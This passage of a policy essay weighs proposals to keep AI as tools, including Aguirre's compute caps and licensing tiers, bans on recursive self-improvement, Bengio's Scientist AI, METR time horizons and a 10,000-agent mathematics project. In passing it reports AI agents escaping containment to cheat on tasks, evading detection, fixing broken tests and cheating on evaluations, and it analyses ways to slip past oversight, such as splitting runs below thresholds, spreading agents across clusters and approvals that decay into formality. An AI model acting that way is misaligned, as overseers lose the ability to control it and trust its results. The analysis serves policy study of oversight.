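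Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw today's leading systems. The sponsors' own press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The magazine also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

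The magazine seems right about the wording. Read literally, the bill would make a hospital administrator a criminal for downloading a strong open-weight model to handle invoices, if it could also run AI experiments. The sponsors might reply that they want to stop the leading systems, since the same bill pauses advanced development, but a pause on building new models is very different from a ban on possessing existing ones.

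Other critics object to the ban itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says the ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances and higher productivity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The institute's own statements also differ from the bill on permanence, since their prohibition would end once superintelligence was safe and the public supported it.

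Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). It had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of 2026. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The new bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the larger bill does not do.

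### Where a legal line could fall

A precise definition could build on any of several existing ideas. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the government assess, among other systems, those that might modify themselves to get around human control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Regulators could also regulate what a company does with its models, for instance by forbidding agents to start a large training run without a person's approval.

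The table applies these definitions to three cases. The assistant writes code when an engineer asks for it. The experimenter tests training methods for a week and recommends one to a person, who decides. The closed loop designs, trains and deploys its own successor without anyone approving any step.

| Definition | Assistant | Experimenter | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research (Sanders and Casar) | Covered if its model could do the other jobs | Covered | Covered |
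| Designed so that it can improve itself autonomously (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*) | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| AI makes a company's progress dramatically faster (Anthropic's policy) | Adds to the total | Adds to the total | Adds to the total |
| Might modify itself to get around human control (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it could evade its overseers |
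| Starts a large training run without a person's approval | Not covered | Not covered if its tests are small | Covered |

Anthropic's threshold comes closest to measuring the danger, because speed would make a runaway hard to stop. But applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, and the company holds most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted from the published assessment much of what METR found most informative. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, and a court would find it hard to convict anyone on that basis.

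Requiring a person's approval is easier to enforce and would not restrict coding assistants. A government could apply the rule to training runs above 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre's threshold for reporting, and have inspectors compare each company's approvals with its training logs. Brakel notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site safety inspectors in September. A rival state would learn much less from telemetry, which records how much a chip computes but not who started the job.

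Approval could become a formality. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day would now contribute over 4,500. Reviewing them carefully, even at a brisk 400 lines an hour, would take more than 11 hours. Agents could also run a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, all well below the threshold, and show a person only the winning method. That person would then approve the final training run without understanding the research behind it.

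Legislators can also use computation to decide which systems a law covers, then judge those systems by their properties. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill takes this approach. According to Congress Docket, it would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it also defines superintelligence by traits such as long-term autonomous operation. A rule like this would exempt the hospital administrator if the model was small enough. But it would also exempt a small model that was good at AI research, so better algorithms would weaken the rule just as they weaken a cap.

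The scores below are for late 2026 and compare a cap like Aguirre's with a ban on recursive self-improvement.

| Test | Cap on computation | Ban on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Good. The limit is a number, though the rules for counting leave gaps. | Poor. The definitions disagree about agents that companies already use. |
| Verification | Fair. Large clusters are hard to hide, but AI chips still lack secure meters. | Fair within a country, where inspectors can read a company's logs. Poor between rivals. |
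| Resistance to evasion | Fair at first, then poor. Better algorithms let developers do more below the limit. | Fair. Better algorithms don't help, but companies can have people approve work they haven't understood. |
| Protection of useful tools | Fair. Narrow systems are mostly unaffected, but a large, harmless model is illegal. | Good if the ban covers only unapproved training runs. Very poor if it covers every system able to speed up AI research. |

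## Whether a capable general system can remain a tool

Caps, liability rules and bans on dangerous properties would leave developers free to build tools. Aguirre hopes these tools will include very capable general systems, such as an oracle that answers expert questions on any subject but takes no action. In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, though, he concedes that greatly increasing any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. He is most concerned that someone could easily make a highly capable general system autonomous. If so, the most valuable tools could be turned into AGI with little extra work.

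### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that its researchers assumed, with almost no argument, that AGI would be an agent.

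Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver decides whether to take it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes the action and its likely effects to a person. If a programmer can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. The resulting tool differs from an agent locked in a box because it has no aim of its own for the box to frustrate.

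Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default. A tool that lacked data could list what it needed and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. Some people might build agents anyway to gain power, but he thought security measures should be used to stop them. Aguirre's plan is close to what Karnofsky had in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that this simple description leaves out most of the difficulty. A general version of Google Maps would have to work out what its user wants, predict the effects of actions on the world, search among far more plans than any computer can check, and explain the result. If it recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure a cancer, people couldn't confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. If programmers respond by rewarding plans that users find convincing,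 they train the system to influence its users. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software doesn't make suggestions. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture because asking the driver would be slow and wouldn't improve the result.

Karnofsky's separation is usually reversible, since anyone who can leave out the execution step can put it back. *Tools want to become agents* describes one reason users might do so. The AI is itself one of its user's resources, and often the most effective one. Someone who asks for the best plan to win a market may therefore get a plan in which the AI runs the campaign.

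### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will be worth more than tools because they don't wait for people, and more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast while that person stays. The cost of human approval therefore depends on how long everything else takes:

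- An agent takes one second for each step and a person takes a minute to approve it. Removing the person makes the work 61 times as fast.
- A laboratory experiment takes 90 days and a scientist takes a day to review the plan. Removing the scientist makes the work about 1% faster.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players at first used computers to catch their own blunders, and later chose among moves the computers suggested. Branwen writes that human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

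Later events support the economic claim. In March 2025, Aguirre noted that the major companies had informally named that year the "year of the agent". Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct Claude and review the code it writes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says companies build agents because their users want them.

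Branwen acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop this shift from tools to agents, so his claim is mainly about what companies do when they are free to choose. Aguirre also expects them to choose agents, which is why he wants strict liability for agents. The economic argument counts against his plan only if agents are so profitable that companies or governments would evade or repeal the rules.

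### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen's other claim is a bigger problem for Aguirre's plan, because it implies that tools would be worse than agents even at answering questions. An agent can always choose to just answer, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool, and better when choosing its actions helps.

Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to the nearest degree, and the answer lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If other people choose the test temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it chooses them itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and finish in ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. AlphaGo similarly gained from exploring on its own. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by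 playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain.

However, Branwen's argument uses a very broad notion of action, which includes a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. Every leading language model makes choices of the first kind, yet GPT-4 wasn't autonomous by Aguirre's test. The melting-point program isn't dangerous either. The argument gives developers a good reason to build choices into training and computation, but it doesn't follow that the finished system must pursue goals in the world.

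The evidence since 2016 is mixed. For several years, the most general systems came from training on fixed collections of text, which one wouldn't have expected from Branwen's argument. Reinforcement learning then made systems much more capable, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed. But o3 gained from choices about its own computation, by learning to reason at length before answering, which didn't require it to act in the outside world.

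Evidence on whether AI systems can choose experiments well varies by field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compares biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money. In those two fields, AI systems can propose many solutions, score each one and keep the best, which has brought progress on some decades-old problems. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each answers only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

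Agents therefore have their clearest advantage in digital work, where waiting for a person also slows the work most. In a laboratory, much less is lost when a tool recommends the next experiment and leaves the decision to a scientist. This is encouraging for medical research with tools, but discouraging for a ban on agents that write software.

### Limited planning, oracles and narrow models

Training on fixed text doesn't guarantee a passive system, because people wrote most of the text and people have goals. Branwen thought the possibility of a tool containing an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Further training for effectiveness may strengthen this tendency. *If Anyone Builds It* cites o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Testers had given o1 the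 means to act, so the case doesn't show that a model that can only answer would take similar initiative.

Aguirre suggests that developers could keep a general system from becoming autonomous by training either "myopic" systems that are deliberately weak at planning or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both approaches would make the system less useful. A system that plans badly can't design a long series of experiments. An oracle could refuse to say which drug a company should test next but still estimate how likely each of 50 drugs is to work, so the company could rank them itself.

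Limiting generality is more reliable. Nobody could get AlphaFold to run a business, for example. Aguirre also proposes an intermediate design, in which developers spend half of their permitted computation on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. He expects this to produce superhuman ability in that range and nearly human ability elsewhere. But some apparently narrow tasks require broad knowledge. He gives the example of driving, where handling rare situations safely requires understanding a lot about the world.

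### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. They propose a general system called "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances.

In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that recent AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace such problems to two stages of training. Models learn to imitate human drives from human text, and developers then reward them for answers people like, which teaches the models to influence people.

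The proposed remedy changes both stages. Software would first rewrite the training text as statements about who said what. Given the sentence "This drug is safe", the system would learn that a certain company published it on a certain date, rather than learn to continue it, and would treat the drug's safety as a separate question. Similarly, it would learn a threat in a novel as a fact about the novel rather than as a pattern to copy. A component called the Predictor would then estimate from all the evidence the probability that any given statement is true.

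Developers would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Drivers change the traffic when they follow advice from Google Maps, so a traffic model rewarded for accurate forecasts could raise its score by sending everyone down the same road, which would make the jam easy to predict. If developers train a model only on a fixed set of past data, manipulating traffic can't improve its score. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a separate program would withhold any answer that seemed likely to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much.

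Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised networks are grouped by the size of their errors, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

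They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the Predictor misjudged perhaps 100 replies to each of them. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the result is this small only if they are, and a network's errors are often related. A single learned error, such as treating gradual influence as harmless, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. If one network in a thousand had that error, R would be about 10^−3. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by gaps in the data.

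Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could show that R is too high by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is low. They also haven't yet specified a complete method for rewriting the training text.

The results so far are theoretical. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work. The system will at first supervise agents rather than replace them, watching other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocking actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

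LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that developers never train the Predictor to act, but Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't stop anyone from using it inside an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the best one, which is the step Karnofsky left out. A Predictor with no goals would make the agent's forecasts more trustworthy, but the agent would still pursue whatever goal its owner chose.

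### A probability and a reason to believe it

Aguirre allows tools some autonomy if their developers can guarantee limits on what the tools will do. He wants each guarantee to include the probability of failure and a justification for that number, as in aviation and other safety-critical fields. Engineers in those fields calculate figures such as the average time between failures and defend them in safety cases. A company's claim that its agent almost never exceeded its permissions would not meet this standard, because it lacks a specific probability and evidence to support it.

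Testing can give us reason to believe that a system rarely fails, but it takes a lot of tests. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a service that performed ten million actions a day would fail about ten times a day. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

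Aguirre thinks formal verification could do much better. Programmers state a property in logic, for example that a program sends no commands after it receives a stop signal, and then prove that the program has it. This works for small programs. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years.

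Neural networks are much harder to verify. In 2017, researchers proved several properties of networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons and about 13,000 weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 million times as large. Later methods can handle much bigger networks, but they mostly prove narrow properties, such as that tiny changes to a picture won't change how the network labels it.

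Aguirre expected AI to make such proofs easier to produce, and AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs that computers can check. People still have to decide what to prove. It is fairly easy to write "stops when told" in logic, but nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm". Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that holds up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

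Karnofsky was sceptical of proofs too. He pointed to cryptographers, who have often found that a proof of security contained a mistake or used the wrong definition of security. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that an all-powerful agent was safe. Proving that an off switch works is a much more modest goal than proving that such an agent is safe.

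The most practical approach is to verify the wrapper, Aguirre's term for the ordinary software around a network. Programmers could prove that a wrapper never spends more than $1,000 or contacts a computer that isn't on an approved list, whatever the network inside it does. But the proof holds only if people set up the wrapper and the machines correctly. In Anthropic's incidents of 2026, a configuration error connected the test systems to the internet, and a proof about the software alone wouldn't have prevented that. No existing method gives a comparable guarantee about how a frontier model itself behaves.

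### Three systems of late 2026

The table uses the three tests from Keep the Future Human to classify Claude sold as an agent, the same model limited to answering questions, and AlphaFold.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as an agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |
| The same model, answering only | Strong if someone can easily make it act | Strong | Strong | RT-3, otherwise RT-2 |
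| AlphaFold | Not strong | Not strong | Strong | RT-1 |

Claude is easiest to classify when it works as an agent. It then belongs, by Aguirre's criteria, in the tier that needs approval before training, though it may still fall short of his stricter definition of AGI. Aguirre counted GPT-4 as strongly general and o3 as strongly intelligent, and the Claude models of late 2026 are well ahead of both. Claude also routinely performs many-step tasks without much oversight, and it did so when it broke into real computer systems during security tests.

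AlphaFold is easy to place as well. A user could run it in a loop for a year and get nothing but protein structures.

How the answering-only model is classified depends on what counts as a small change. The autonomy test covers a system that someone can "easily" make perform many-step tasks. The safe harbor for passive systems requires a system to stay passive "even under modest modification". The answering-only model uses the agent's weights, which the developer has already trained to act. The developer could restore the agent by changing a setting. A customer with programming access could write a short program that carries out the model's answers, and anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

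However, a model can't count as autonomous merely because it can be connected to such a program. People had done that with GPT-4 by 2023, and Aguirre still doesn't count it as autonomous. Those early agents often got stuck or repeated the same steps. A regulator could make "modest" precise by giving two engineers a week and $10,000 of computing time, then measuring how many long tasks the modified system completes. GPT-4 would probably have failed most of them. A current model that had only lost its permission to act would do about as well as the original agent.

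The phrase therefore excludes the answering-only model from the safe harbor. Offering the model only through a chat window and blocking automated use would not qualify it, because the safe harbor depends on what the AI can do after a small change. The developer would probably have to train a separate model that was bad at long tasks, and that model would also be somewhat worse at reasoning through hard problems.

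This strict reading also weakens the incentive the safe harbors are supposed to create. If an oracle and an agent with the same weights face the same liability, a company gains little legal protection by selling the oracle. Regulators could instead judge the whole service, including who has access to the weights and how well the company protects them. That would reward companies for selling oracles, but the public would depend on those companies to keep the restrictions in place and the weights secure.

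## Whether scaffolding and combination turn tools into agents

A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. Developers call this kind of software scaffolding. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run, such as opening a file or searching the web. The model replies with the next step and the tool to use for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished.

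### An invoice check in twenty steps

Suppose an office manager wants to know which of eight supplier invoices don't match the orders. A model in a chat window can explain how to check them, but the manager has to compare the documents.

With a scaffold, the model first requests a list of the files in the invoice folder, and the program returns it. The model then requests the eight invoices and the eight orders one at a time, and writes a table of the differences. It looks up the address of a supplier that charged $400 too much and writes that supplier an email. The whole task takes 20 steps. The model's weights don't change during the task, and its only memory of earlier steps is the text that the program sends it each time.

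Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive systems, whose users take the actions, to autonomous agents. A customer who can edit a model's list of tools can move the same model along that spectrum in a few minutes. For example, when a model's only email tool saves drafts, a manager still decides whether to send each message, but if a programmer adds a tool that sends email, the model can send messages without anyone's approval.

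### Small errors over many steps

The loop is only useful if the model gets nearly every step right. Suppose it succeeds at each step 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing the invoice check is then

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

Small improvements in reliability make a large difference to the length of task an agent can finish:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Steps it can finish half the time | Steps it can finish 80% of the time |
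|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 | 2 |
| 97% | 54% | 23 | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 | 223 |

Someone who asks a model single questions would hardly notice if its reliability per step rose from 99% to 99.9%, but an agent could then complete tasks ten times as long. This probably explains much of the difference between the GPT-4 agents of 2023, which kept getting stuck, and current ones that run on a similar loop.

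Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent corrects two of every three errors before they do damage, 97% reliability works like 99%. A scaffold can help by running tests or by having a second copy of the model check the first one's work.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures agents by their "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

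In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon on software tasks at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, GPT-5 made a mistake that ruined the task about once per 3.3 hours of human work, and Opus 4.6 about once per 17 hours.

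The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks, which made its horizon hard to measure. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

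Critics of the method have found the trend more trustworthy than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

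METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, and the article gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. Cotra gives a slower rate for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year.

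Models did much worse where the task called for judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. The two findings are consistent only if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR.

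A long horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over all shorter tasks. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limits that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and finishes 12-hour tasks half the time, it would reach 98% only on tasks of about 21 minutes. The gap may be wider in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

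### Building a capable system from limited parts

Scaffolding can also connect several models. Keep the Future Human proposes using this to get much of what AGI would offer without building AGI. AI components and ordinary programs would work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would be "strictly controllable".

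Aguirre credits the idea of modular, interpretable AI to Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) and to the Open Agency Architecture of David Dalrymple and others. He accepts that such systems may take more engineering than one huge network. He thinks compute caps would help here, because a developer who can't train a larger network has a reason to combine smaller ones.

The main objection is that a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. A thermometer, a switch and a heater can keep a room at 20 degrees when connected, though none of them can do it alone. Suppose an online shop uses one model to write offers and another to predict sales, and an ordinary program keeps whichever offers sell best. Neither model aims to mislead customers, and the programmers may never have thought about deception. But if misleading offers sell, the shop will produce more of them, and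 will switch to new ones as customers learn to distrust the old.

Autonomy can arise in the same way. A model that can only write plans becomes part of an agent when combined with a simple program that carries out written instructions. Bengio's Predictor would also become an agent if someone put it in a loop that acted on its forecasts.

This doesn't refute Aguirre, since he makes control a condition of the design and doesn't assume that weak parts guarantee it. His condition is realistic for a fixed pipeline. In the shop, data passes through a few channels that a programmer chose, and an inspector can log all of them and notice what kind of offer the program keeps. The condition is much less realistic for a team in which any agent can message any other, because a team of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs. Keep the Future Human calls for components to communicate in ways that people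 can follow, even where less intelligible messages would be more efficient, but people can't follow millions of messages even if each one is readable.

The caps give developers a reason to combine models, but they don't favour a transparent pipeline of specialists over a team made of many copies of the best model the caps allow. The team is usually less work to build.

The autonomy test in the licensing rules covers what someone could easily make a model do, so a strong general planner would be in the AGI tier even before anyone connected it to anything. This stops developers from avoiding regulation by selling an agent as two separate parts. But Aguirre's composites would then have to do without such a planner, their most useful component, and rely on something like a mediocre general model directing several narrow experts.

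### When a team does better than one model

Aguirre describes a simple team for mathematics, in which one copy of a model writes several solutions, another checks them, and a third combines the results. METR tested GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A perfect checker that picked out the successful attempts could therefore raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds. More copies attempting the same tasks would add very little.

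A team can do more if it divides the work and shares what it learns. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is a striking example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

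OpenAI launched groups of agents on September 1, using an internal model stronger than any it had released. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. A group of nearly 100 agents first settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that result, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others.

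The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. It sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

If all its agents had run the whole time, the group would have used 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many as the group of 100. OpenAI didn't report how far one agent would get with the same number of tokens, so we can't tell how much of the result came from teamwork and how much from the new model. OpenAI also concentrated on this problem because it looked the most promising, so a team of this size might well fail at another equally famous problem.

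Mathematics suits a team of models unusually well, because one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail, and ordinary software can check it. Many tasks have no such check, so another model has to evaluate the results, and it may share the first one's faults. In METR (2026), an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, and a hundred copies might all make the same ones.

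Using the strongest available model as the judge may not solve this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

### Ten thousand agents under the caps

OpenAI hasn't said how many chips the Navier–Stokes team used. Assume that each agent had one chip like the H100, running at 10^15 FLOP/s. Then

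speed: 10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP/s

total: 10^19 × 88 × 3,600 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The speed is a tenth of Aguirre's cap on speed, and the total is about 0.3% of his cap on total computation, which is 10^27 FLOP. At this speed, the team could work for three years before its own computation reached the second cap.

The token count allows a rough check on the computation figures. Each agent produced about 41 tokens a second, almost six times the rate that Aguirre takes as keeping up with human thought. If the model uses a trillion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, the figures are much lower than if each agent used one chip. They are much higher if each agent needed 10^16 FLOP/s, the top of the range Aguirre gave in 2025 for producing text at human speed.

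| Assumption | Speed, in FLOP/s | Total over 88 hours, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights per token, counting output only | 8 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| One H100 per agent at full speed | 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Aguirre's upper figure for each agent | 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

The first row is too low because it leaves out the computation for reading files and messages. The third is probably too high, since Aguirre noted at the time that newer models needed far less computation. The team reaches the speed cap only in the third row, and even there it doesn't exceed it.

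The project was also cheap for its importance. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that, or about $7 per agent-hour.

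### Which provisions would catch the team

Even if regulators counted all 10,000 connected agents as one system, on the central assumption it would be well below the speed cap. Its total computation would also include the model's training, which may have exceeded the cap of 10^27 FLOP, as the training of other leading models probably has. In that case, running even one copy of the model would be illegal. If the training stayed under the cap, running the agents would add almost nothing to the total.

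The chip controls would make such a team visible if it ran in one cluster, since 10,000 H100s is ten times the size at which Keep the Future Human would require a cluster to get regular permission. A developer could avoid this by spreading the agents over 11 smaller clusters, because agents exchange only text and don't need the fast links that training usually needs. The team's total output was about 410,000 tokens a second, or about 13 megabits a second, which a home internet connection could carry.

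The team would clearly fail the test for the passive safe harbor. Smithsonian Magazine describes the agents as working "largely autonomously". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also calls them autonomous, though under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions seem fair, because staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed on results, but didn't approve the steps in between. OpenAI would therefore have faced strict liability for any harm. This would have cost OpenAI nothing, since a proof harms nobody, but the rule would matter far more for a team looking for flaws in banking software.

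Licensing would have the strongest effect if it came early enough. OpenAI began training the new model on August 28, only four days before it launched the agents, and replaced the model with a further trained version while they worked. Rules that begin at deployment would not have covered the project unless they counted internal use as deployment. Regulators have to approve a plan before training in the AGI tier, and that plan could limit how many copies work together, which tools they have and how long they may run without a person's decision. The published tiers don't mention any of these limits.

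A rule requiring human approval between steps would have changed the project most. The agents sent between eight and nine messages every second. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each one, approvals would have kept about 256 people busy around the clock. Those people would have seen little of what the agents did, because the agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. Reading everything within the 88 hours would have taken about 82,000 people, each reading five tokens a second.

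### Approvals that become routine

Approving every step is feasible for smaller jobs like the invoice check, but people have less and less reason to do it properly as the agent improves. Suppose the manager earns $40 an hour and takes a minute to check each email before it goes out. The cost of finding one mistake is then:

- $67 if the agent gets 99% of its emails right
- $667 if it gets 99.9% right
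- $6,667 if it gets 99.99% right

At some point the checking costs more than the mistakes, and a sensible company tells the manager to stop checking, or gives her so many emails that she can only approve them unread. She also loses practice at spotting mistakes. If 99.99% of the emails are good, someone who checks 100 a day would see a bad one about once every 100 working days. On all the other days, approving everything unread would look the same as doing the job well.

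Careful checking would still be worthwhile for society when the harm could kill thousands of people. But the company pays for the checking, while most of the harm would fall on others. Even with stakes this high, nearly every request the reviewer sees is fine.

Regulators could measure the decline by having an auditor mix known bad requests in with the real ones. If reviewers caught all of 300 such requests, the auditor could be 95% confident that they missed fewer than 1% of that kind. A safety case could include an updated figure every few months. The test works only for mistakes that auditors know how to imitate, and Aguirre worries most about mistakes that would come from systems whose plans people can't follow.

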